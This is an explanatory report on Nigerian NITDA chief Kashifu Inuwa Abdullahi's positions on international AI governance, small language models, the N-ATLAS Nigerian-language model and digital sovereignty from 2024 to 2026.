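By the time Edet read the speech, governments had promised every country a seat in one new forum. They made the promise in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to the broader Pact for the Future. They adopted the Compact without a vote on 22 September 2024, at the UN's Summit of the Future in New York (Davies, 2024).

The Compact's passage on AI appears in ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*. Governments agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI with balanced geographic representation and to start a global dialogue on AI governance, both within the UN. They also agreed to help developing countries build the capacity to use, develop and govern AI.

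How to fund this remained a key point throughout the negotiations, according to the South Centre's *Global Digital Compact* (2025), a brief from a think tank of developing countries, and the final text contains several proposals on it. The UN's expert body had estimated that a fund for AI capacity would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind. It found no existing global fund with the size and mandate to provide this.

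Abdullahi was in New York that month, but the coverage doesn't connect him with the Compact or with AI. Access News' *NITDA DG Showcases Nigeria’s Digital Transformation at 79th UN General Assembly* reports that he spoke on a panel about Africa's digital transformation, which the Danish consulate hosted with the UN Development Programme and the software company cBrain. At UN headquarters, during the Summit of the Future, he took part in a session on digital public goods, such as open software that any country can use. He also joined the launch of a framework of safeguards for digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as digital identity and payments.

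His meetings covered similar themes. He discussed training and cybersecurity with Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the International Telecommunication Union, and reviewed a development programme with a vice president of Cisco, the network equipment maker. The panels, launch and bilateral talks were not negotiations. The account reads like a flattering agency press release, so it would probably have included anything notable Abdullahi said about AI rules.

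### Riyadh, December 2024

On 18 December, two months after the speech, Abdullahi answered a question in person at a workshop at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh, where governments, companies and civil society discuss internet policy but do not negotiate. The African Peer Review Mechanism, through which African Union members review one another's governance, hosted the workshop.

The captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *WS55 Future of Governance in Africa* (2024) attribute Abdullahi's answer to Nasir Aminu, Nigeria's ambassador to Ethiopia, who had spoken earlier. Digital Watch's *WS #55 Future of Governance in Africa* (2024) has a better text, but labels the speaker only "Speaker 5". There is little doubt that it was Abdullahi, because the moderator put the question to him and thanked "Dr. Kashifu" afterwards.

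The moderator asked what NITDA was doing to encourage informed and ethical debate in future elections. Abdullahi talked about social media and did not mention AI. He said governments had no "legal books or history books" to learn from when regulating these platforms, so they had to "co-create" the rules. He had also used the word "co-create" in 2022.

His example was Nigeria's Code of Practice for online platforms. When the government banned Twitter in 2021, he said, it had no contact with the big technology companies, so NITDA stepped in to establish it. The code requires platforms to register in Nigeria, respect its laws, remove unlawful posts immediately, and review lawful but harmful posts before taking them down. NITDA also got them to work with Nigerian fact-checkers, because foreign ones could misread even Nigerian English. According to Abdullahi, the platforms' latest annual report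 showed that they had removed more than 60 million harmful items, and in the first half of 2024 the companies paid more than 2.5 trillion naira in value-added tax.

He said Nigeria had needed the code because most developing countries lack digital sovereignty, by which he meant control over their data and over how platforms operate. The big companies decide these matters without consulting such countries, and "they don't listen to us in most cases". He said the code had "brought them to the table".

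The moderator put the question on AI to Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez, a Mexican lawyer who had served on the UN's expert body. She cited the 118 countries and said that more than 50 of them were African (the report's figure is 48). She argued that national and regional rules alone would leave a patchwork, and that countries in the Global South cooperate better with one another than with the North because they understand each other's problems. Edet had read out a similar argument on behalf of Lagos and Nairobi that October, but Abdullahi did not make it in Riyadh.

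### What a seat is worth

Even a country with a well-prepared delegation gets little from a seat if it cannot carry out what it agrees to. Sandra Tombe and Naomi Kilungu develop this objection in *Priorities for Africa* (2026), a brief for the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington. They argue that Africa needs global governance but that it is not enough, because people suffer AI's harms locally and need strong national institutions to protect them. Africa has only 2 percent of the world's data centres, which leaves it dependent on foreign technology.

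Their case study of Kenya challenges the view that a seat at international talks should come first, because Kenya's seat at two summits did not protect protesters from their own government. Kenya, like Nigeria, had agreed to the texts at both Bletchley and Seoul. In June 2024, a month after Seoul, young Kenyans protested against a tax bill, using AI tools to explain and translate it. Tombe and Kilungu describe networks of accounts that responded with pro-government hashtags and AI-generated pictures, some suggesting that Russia was behind the protests. They hold the state responsible for abusing AI and say it also ordered an internet shutdown.

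The UN's experts also wrote that representation is "not enough" without action to carry out commitments. Abdullahi does not really disagree, since he said in the October speech that Africa had to invest in local capacity to play an active part in regulation.

Building that capacity takes years, though, and others will keep writing rules in the meantime, which countries that arrive late may have to accept. A good precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which the UN report cites for another purpose. The G7 founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its recommendations are not backed by a treaty, yet countries far outside the G7 follow them because failing to comply damages the reputations of governments and companies.

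So far this reply works poorly for most of the AI texts in the UN count. Bletchley and Seoul do not bind even the countries that agreed to them, let alone latecomers. The UN dialogue produces only summaries by its co-chairs, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*. There may also never be a single forum for AI governance. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues that it is too early to consolidate and that many separate efforts work better. If so, a country with few specialists has to choose its meetings carefully.

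The reply is much stronger for technical standards. The UN experts counted 6 AI standards published by the main international standards bodies by 2019, and 117 by mid-2024. Once companies build products to a standard and buyers ask for it, a country that had no part in writing the standard will find it hard to avoid. Standards are also among NITDA's legal functions, so Abdullahi's agency could use a seat most easily here.

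Waiting is also risky with autonomous weapons. Tombe and Kilungu cite what they describe as a fully autonomous drone used in Libya in 2020, and they want the African Union to take part in UN talks on such weapons. Better regulators in Abuja would not stop an armed group across the border from buying them.

Nigeria's experience with social media suggests that a country can sometimes get technology companies to listen without a global forum. By Abdullahi's account, the companies agreed to talk because of a national code, which the government could enforce because they wanted to operate in Nigeria. But a platform can remove a post in one country at a time, and a Nigerian code would have far less influence over how a company in California trains a model or what it tests before release.

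## From a say in the rules to African models, data and computing, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Abdullahi began to talk less about who writes the rules for AI and more about who builds and owns the systems. He had already named local talent, research and products as a way for Africa to gain influence in his October 2024 speech. Over the next two years these became his main subjects, which he raised mostly at trade shows, conferences and side events.

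### Marrakech, April 2025

At GITEX Africa, a technology trade show in Marrakech, Abdullahi sat on a panel about AI and leadership with Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, and OpenAI's head of Africa, Emmanuel Lubanzadio. Much of his advice was for managers, who he said should give AI a role in everyday tasks, keep a person in charge of its output, and assume that today's system is the worst they will ever use. He called this "co-intelligence". The term and most of the advice closely match *Co-Intelligence*, a 2024 book by the American business professor Ethan Mollick.

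According to Alao in *Africa Must Lead the AI Revolution Through Strategic Leadership, Inclusive Innovation*, Abdullahi contrasted two ways of regulating. A regulator can publish guidelines and expect companies to comply, or it can let developers build applications first and then agree with them on guardrails. He preferred the second method for AI, the same position as in the traffic light argument from Riyadh.

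Abdullahi's newer theme was data, which he said "most of the time, does not represent the reality" (Riliwan, 2025, *AI Revolution*). He wanted every citizen, culture and value to be "digitally visible". Attending summits does little to achieve this. If a model was trained on hardly any Hausa, somebody has to collect Hausa text and speech and train on it. That may be why his attention moved towards building AI.

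### The case for small language models

The next month, Abdullahi gave his fullest account of what Africa should build, recommending small language models in an interview for TechCabal's *NITDA's Kashifu Inuwa sees small language models as Africa's entry into AI*.

A language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Models with up to about ten billion parameters are usually called small, though there is no official limit, and the largest have a trillion or more. A standard model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every word or piece of a word (a "token") that it produces. It must also hold all its parameters in memory. At the common size of two bytes each, 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card. Rounding each number to half a byte cuts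 that to 4 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2,000 gigabytes, which requires many specialised chips working together.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, so small models also take less computation to train. But they hold less knowledge and are usually worse at reasoning.

"We don't need huge infrastructure to build our models," Abdullahi said, giving the example of Afro-SLM, which the Nigerian start-up EqualyzAI designed for African languages and for places without an internet connection. American companies had spent heavily on computing before the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a developer could manage with less, so he thought African governments that rushed to buy chips might buy too many. He wanted Africa to concentrate on talent and applications "while watching them do the infrastructure race".

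The DeepSeek example supports Abdullahi's case less than it seems to. He mentioned distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Somebody must build the larger model first, and its owner may forbid others from using its outputs this way. A country that relies on distillation saves money but still depends on whoever keeps building the larger models.

There is good evidence for his view, at least in translation. *The African Languages Lab* (2026) describes a model with only one billion parameters that matched or beat Google Translate in several languages, including Yoruba, after its developers trained it on targeted data. They concluded that scarce data limits AI in such languages more than model size does. Translation is a narrow task, however, and a small model that translates well may still give poor medical advice.

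In the same interview, Abdullahi said Nigeria needed about eight data centres the size of those Google or Amazon operates. He wanted them more for banks, oil companies and government than for training AI, and he estimated that only 5 to 10 percent of government services were digital. NITDA was discussing a "sovereign cloud" with Google, meaning large-scale computing inside Nigeria that could also serve West and Central Africa. His plan therefore still requires expensive infrastructure, even though small models lower the cost of AI.

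### N-ATLAS, the Nigerian-language model

Tijani, the minister, launched N-ATLAS in New York on 21 September 2025, alongside the UN General Assembly. The Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation & Digital Economy presented it as an open-source model for Nigeria's languages in *Nigeria Launches Landmark AI Model Powered by Awarri to Advance Languages*.

Abdullahi presented the model the next day at a symposium that the African Peer Review Mechanism held at the Nasdaq stock exchange. Haddadi's *Statement on the Occasion of the Forward Africa Leadership Symposium* (2025) gives the date and place. Heads of state and business executives attended the symposium, which was a side event rather than a UN negotiation. He said Nigeria and Africa "must take ownership" of their digital future, according to People and Power's *NITDA DG Showcases Nigeria's AI Progress at Forward African Leaders' Symposium*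 (2025).

Awarri, a Lagos start-up, built N-ATLAS with NITDA's National Centre for AI and Robotics. It consists of one text model and four speech recognition models, covering Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian-accented English. The developers made the text model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means they continued its training on a smaller, specialised set of data. The table draws on Awarri Technologies' *N-ATLaS-LLM* for the technical description, Open Source For You's *Nigeria Unveils Open Source N-ATLAS AI Model to Champion African Languages* (2025) for the speech models, and interviews in TechCabal's *Nigeria wants an AI that speaks like its people* (2025).

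| Part of N-ATLAS | Origin |
|---|---|
| Base text model | Llama-3 8B, by Meta |
| Base speech model | Whisper Small, by OpenAI |
| Text for fine-tuning | Open datasets, translations by Google Translate and OpenAI models, synthetic text from sources such as BBC Pidgin and Punch |
| Speech for fine-tuning | Recordings by thousands of Nigerians |
| Computing | Amazon and Google cloud services |
| Engineering and licence | Awarri and the Nigerian government |

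The text used to fine-tune N-ATLAS came to about 392 million tokens. Meta has said that it trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, about 38,000 times as many. Most of the information in N-ATLAS therefore comes from Meta's training run.

The Nigerian share still made a large difference. Hugging Face's *How much did N-ATLaS-LLM move the needle?* (2025), a community article on the platform that hosts the model, compares N-ATLAS with the instruction-following version of Llama on seven kinds of task, including translation, reading comprehension and mathematics. Average scores out of 100 rose from 28.9 for Llama to 44.1 for N-ATLAS in Hausa, from 27.7 to 38.7 in Igbo and from 24.4 to 38.4 in Yoruba. When the evaluators put a few solved examples in the prompt, N-ATLAS scored between 47.9 and 54.6 in the three languages. English also improved, from 54.8 to 62.8, so part of the gain probably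 came from more practice at following instructions rather than from Nigerian data. Scores in Yoruba and Hausa rose by a little over half, although the evaluators wrote that performance had "nearly doubled". They compared N-ATLAS only with Llama 3, a model from 2024, and not with the best systems then available.

In October 2025, at the GITEX trade show in Dubai, Abdullahi described an indigenous model that "reflects our diversity and eliminates bias". Nwabuokei, writing for NITDA, called it "M-ATLAS" and described it as planned, although N-ATLAS was already out. Awarri's own description doesn't support the claim about bias. It lists "some bias issues", and human raters gave the Hausa answers 1.11 out of 5 for bias and fairness. Awarri doesn't explain that scale, so the score may be less informative than it looks. Yoruba answers averaged 2.69 out of 5 overall, against 4.21 for English.

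Nigeria can run N-ATLAS on its own machines, and Meta cannot switch off a copy already downloaded. This gives Nigeria much more control than it would have if it sent every question to a foreign company's servers. But Nigeria cannot inspect Llama's training data, which Meta has not published, and a better N-ATLAS will need either a better free base model from abroad or far more computing power at home. Sunday Afariogun, Awarri's lead engineer, told TechCabal that Nigeria had no data centres capable of large-scale AI training.

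The description of N-ATLAS as "open source" also needs qualifying. The licence lets an organisation use it freely only up to 1,000 active users in any 30 days, a limit that a successful school app could pass within weeks. Beyond that, the organisation needs a commercial licence from Awarri and the ministry.

### Abuja, November 2025

When Nigeria hosted the International Conference on Theory and Practice of Electronic Governance, a gathering of researchers and officials, Abdullahi pointed out that Africa has nearly 18 percent of the world's people but less than 1 percent of its data centre capacity, BusinessDay reported. Per person, that is less than a twentieth of the capacity in the rest of the world. The Stimson Center's figure of 2 percent is Africa's share of the number of data centres, not of their capacity, so both figures can be right if African centres are smaller than average.

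Abdullahi used this gap to argue for digital sovereignty. He said Africa cannot control its data without local facilities to store, process and protect it. It should therefore expand its own cloud services, keep more data at home and connect its national networks, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *NITDA champions digital sovereignty, regional collaboration*. At two smaller meetings that week, he asked West African states to adopt shared frameworks and African leaders to design their own measure of how mature a country's digital government is. "The future of governance will be co-created, not imported," he said.

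Location alone gives a government less control than this suggests. If a foreign company runs the building in Lagos, the company is subject to its home government as well as to Nigerian police and courts. The American CLOUD Act of 2018, for instance, lets US authorities demand data that US companies store abroad.

### Sovereignty with foreign partners

In 2026, Abdullahi often spoke about biased models. In a virtual address to the InnovateAI Conference in Lagos, around the start of the year, he said that most AI models learn from data collected outside Africa and often handle local dialects and cultures badly. "We cannot just patch it," he said of such a model, adding that developers had to retrain it on representative local data and that Nigeria needed the infrastructure to do so, according to GenTech News' *NITDA DG Reiterates FG Commitment to Responsible and Inclusive AI*. He also said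 it would be hard to build trustworthy AI without understanding how models are trained.

This is a demanding standard. N-ATLAS itself is closer to a patch than to a new model, because Awarri adjusted an existing model whose original training Nigerians cannot examine.

Later in 2026 Emmanuel Edet, who had read the October 2024 speech, read another address for Abdullahi at AI Summit Nigeria in Abuja. In it, Abdullahi called for digital sovereignty and urged Nigerians to become "creators of intelligence rooted in our realities", as Hassan reported for NITDA. Microsoft hosted the summit and organised it with NITDA and the telecoms company MTN.

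An obvious objection is that Nigeria is seeking independence from large foreign technology companies with the help of those same companies. Google is the partner for the sovereign cloud, Awarri rents computing from Google and Amazon, and Microsoft provides the stage. Each profits if Nigeria adopts more AI, and each gains a customer that will find it costly to leave. In Riyadh, Abdullahi himself had warned that such companies were more powerful than some states.

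He replied at InnovateAI that the world is "a global village" and Nigeria has to work with global players, provided they understand local conditions and help build infrastructure there. Hardly any country makes its own chips, cloud software and AI models, so almost no country would be sovereign if that meant doing without foreign suppliers. A more modest definition is that a country is sovereign if it decides which data leaves, can enforce its laws against suppliers and can replace them.

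Abdullahi was most specific about this in September 2026, at a fireside chat during a cloud industry event in Nairobi. Nigeria would concentrate its requirements on sensitive financial records, health information and intelligence data, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Links Data Sovereignty, Ai to Fresh Digital Infrastructure Investment* (2026). Organisations could keep this data in locally controlled facilities and use public clouds for the rest. In the TechCabal interview, he had justified sorting data on the grounds that if Nigeria let no data out, its neighbours would hardly trust it with theirs.

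This answers the objection fairly well for stored records, but less well for AI, where the scarce resources are chips and base models and Nigeria has few alternatives if a supplier raises prices or withdraws. In May 2025 Abdullahi hoped for a clear next step with Google before October. Sixteen months later, in Nairobi, he was still presenting the sovereign cloud to investors as an opportunity.

### Nigeria in the summits and expert bodies

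While Abdullahi was making this case, Nigeria kept endorsing international statements on AI, usually through the ministry. After Bletchley and Seoul, it was among about 60 countries that supported the statement from the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. The Paris statement was closer to Abdullahi's concerns than the Bletchley one because its priorities included wider access to AI and avoiding market concentration. The next summit was in New Delhi in February 2026. It still needs to be confirmed whether Nigeria endorsed its declaration and who represented the government there.

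Nigeria was not a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The network began work in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union, and Kenya was the only African member. The network is the most technical of the forums and the hardest for a country without a testing institute to contribute to.

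Nigeria has had a place in the two main scientific efforts:

- **International AI Safety Report.** This is the report that the governments at Bletchley welcomed. Nigeria's nominee to its advisory panel was Olubunmi Ajala of the communications ministry.
- **UN scientific panel.** The General Assembly appointed 40 experts in February 2026. They include Rita Orji, a Nigerian computer scientist at Dalhousie University in Canada. Members serve in a personal capacity, so she does not speak for Abuja.

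### Geneva, July 2026

The UN panel presented its first annual report on the opening morning of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said the dialogue gave "every country a seat at the table" for the first time, as quoted in ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). This is close to what Abdullahi asked for in 2024. But the dialogue is not a regulatory body, as Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) notes.

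Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended the dialogue, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Recurring themes included unequal access to AI, capacity and infrastructure, human rights and the protection of children. Much of this overlaps with what Abdullahi had been saying since Marrakech. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of four topics for thematic discussion.

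Those totals don't show who led a Nigerian delegation or whether it spoke. Nigeria did have a collective voice through its membership in the Group of 77, the developing countries' coalition at the UN. Uruguay delivered the coalition's joint statement with China, according to the Group of 77 (2026).

Nigerian agencies also took part that week in a neighbouring event, the annual forum of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process on digital development. A country session on 8 July covered Nigeria's work on digital talent, broadband and responsible AI, according to ITU's *Nigeria's Digital Economy* (2026). On 9 July, two days after the governments had finished talking about AI rules, NITDA held a 45-minute session with the Africa ICT Alliance (AfICTA) on digital transformation in Africa. Officials, researchers and technical experts discussed how the continent could act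 on the UN's recent 20-year review of the WSIS process, as AfICTA (2026) reported. The topics announced in AfICTA's *WSIS Forum 2026 to Spotlight Africa's Digital Future* (2026) included connectivity, data governance and skills.

### New York and Kano, autumn 2026

In September 2026 Abdullahi gave a keynote in New York at a dialogue on technology and social business during the UN General Assembly. The Assembly's president, the president of Timor-Leste and the prime minister of Bhutan attended. According to *UNGA 81* (Ajasa, 2026), he told them, "Access must mean agency, not just consumption." He said people should be able to understand and shape AI systems as well as use them, and named four parts of Nigeria's approach: connect, skill, compute and create.

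His example was an AI assistant that helps a farmer read the weather, diagnose a crop disease and find a buyer. It is a good example of useful AI, but the farmer is still a consumer. She would have agency in Abdullahi's sense if, for instance, she could get the system's makers to correct bad advice in her language.

Abdullahi was still Director-General on 5 November 2026, when he spoke to journalists at the Global Tech Africa conference in Kano, which NITDA helped organise. He wanted young Nigerians to lead in global technology, according to THISDAYLIVE's *Nigerian Youth Must Lead Global Tech Space, Says NITDA DG* (2026). allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that he also described the government's plans for broadband, local talent and more domestic computing capacity.
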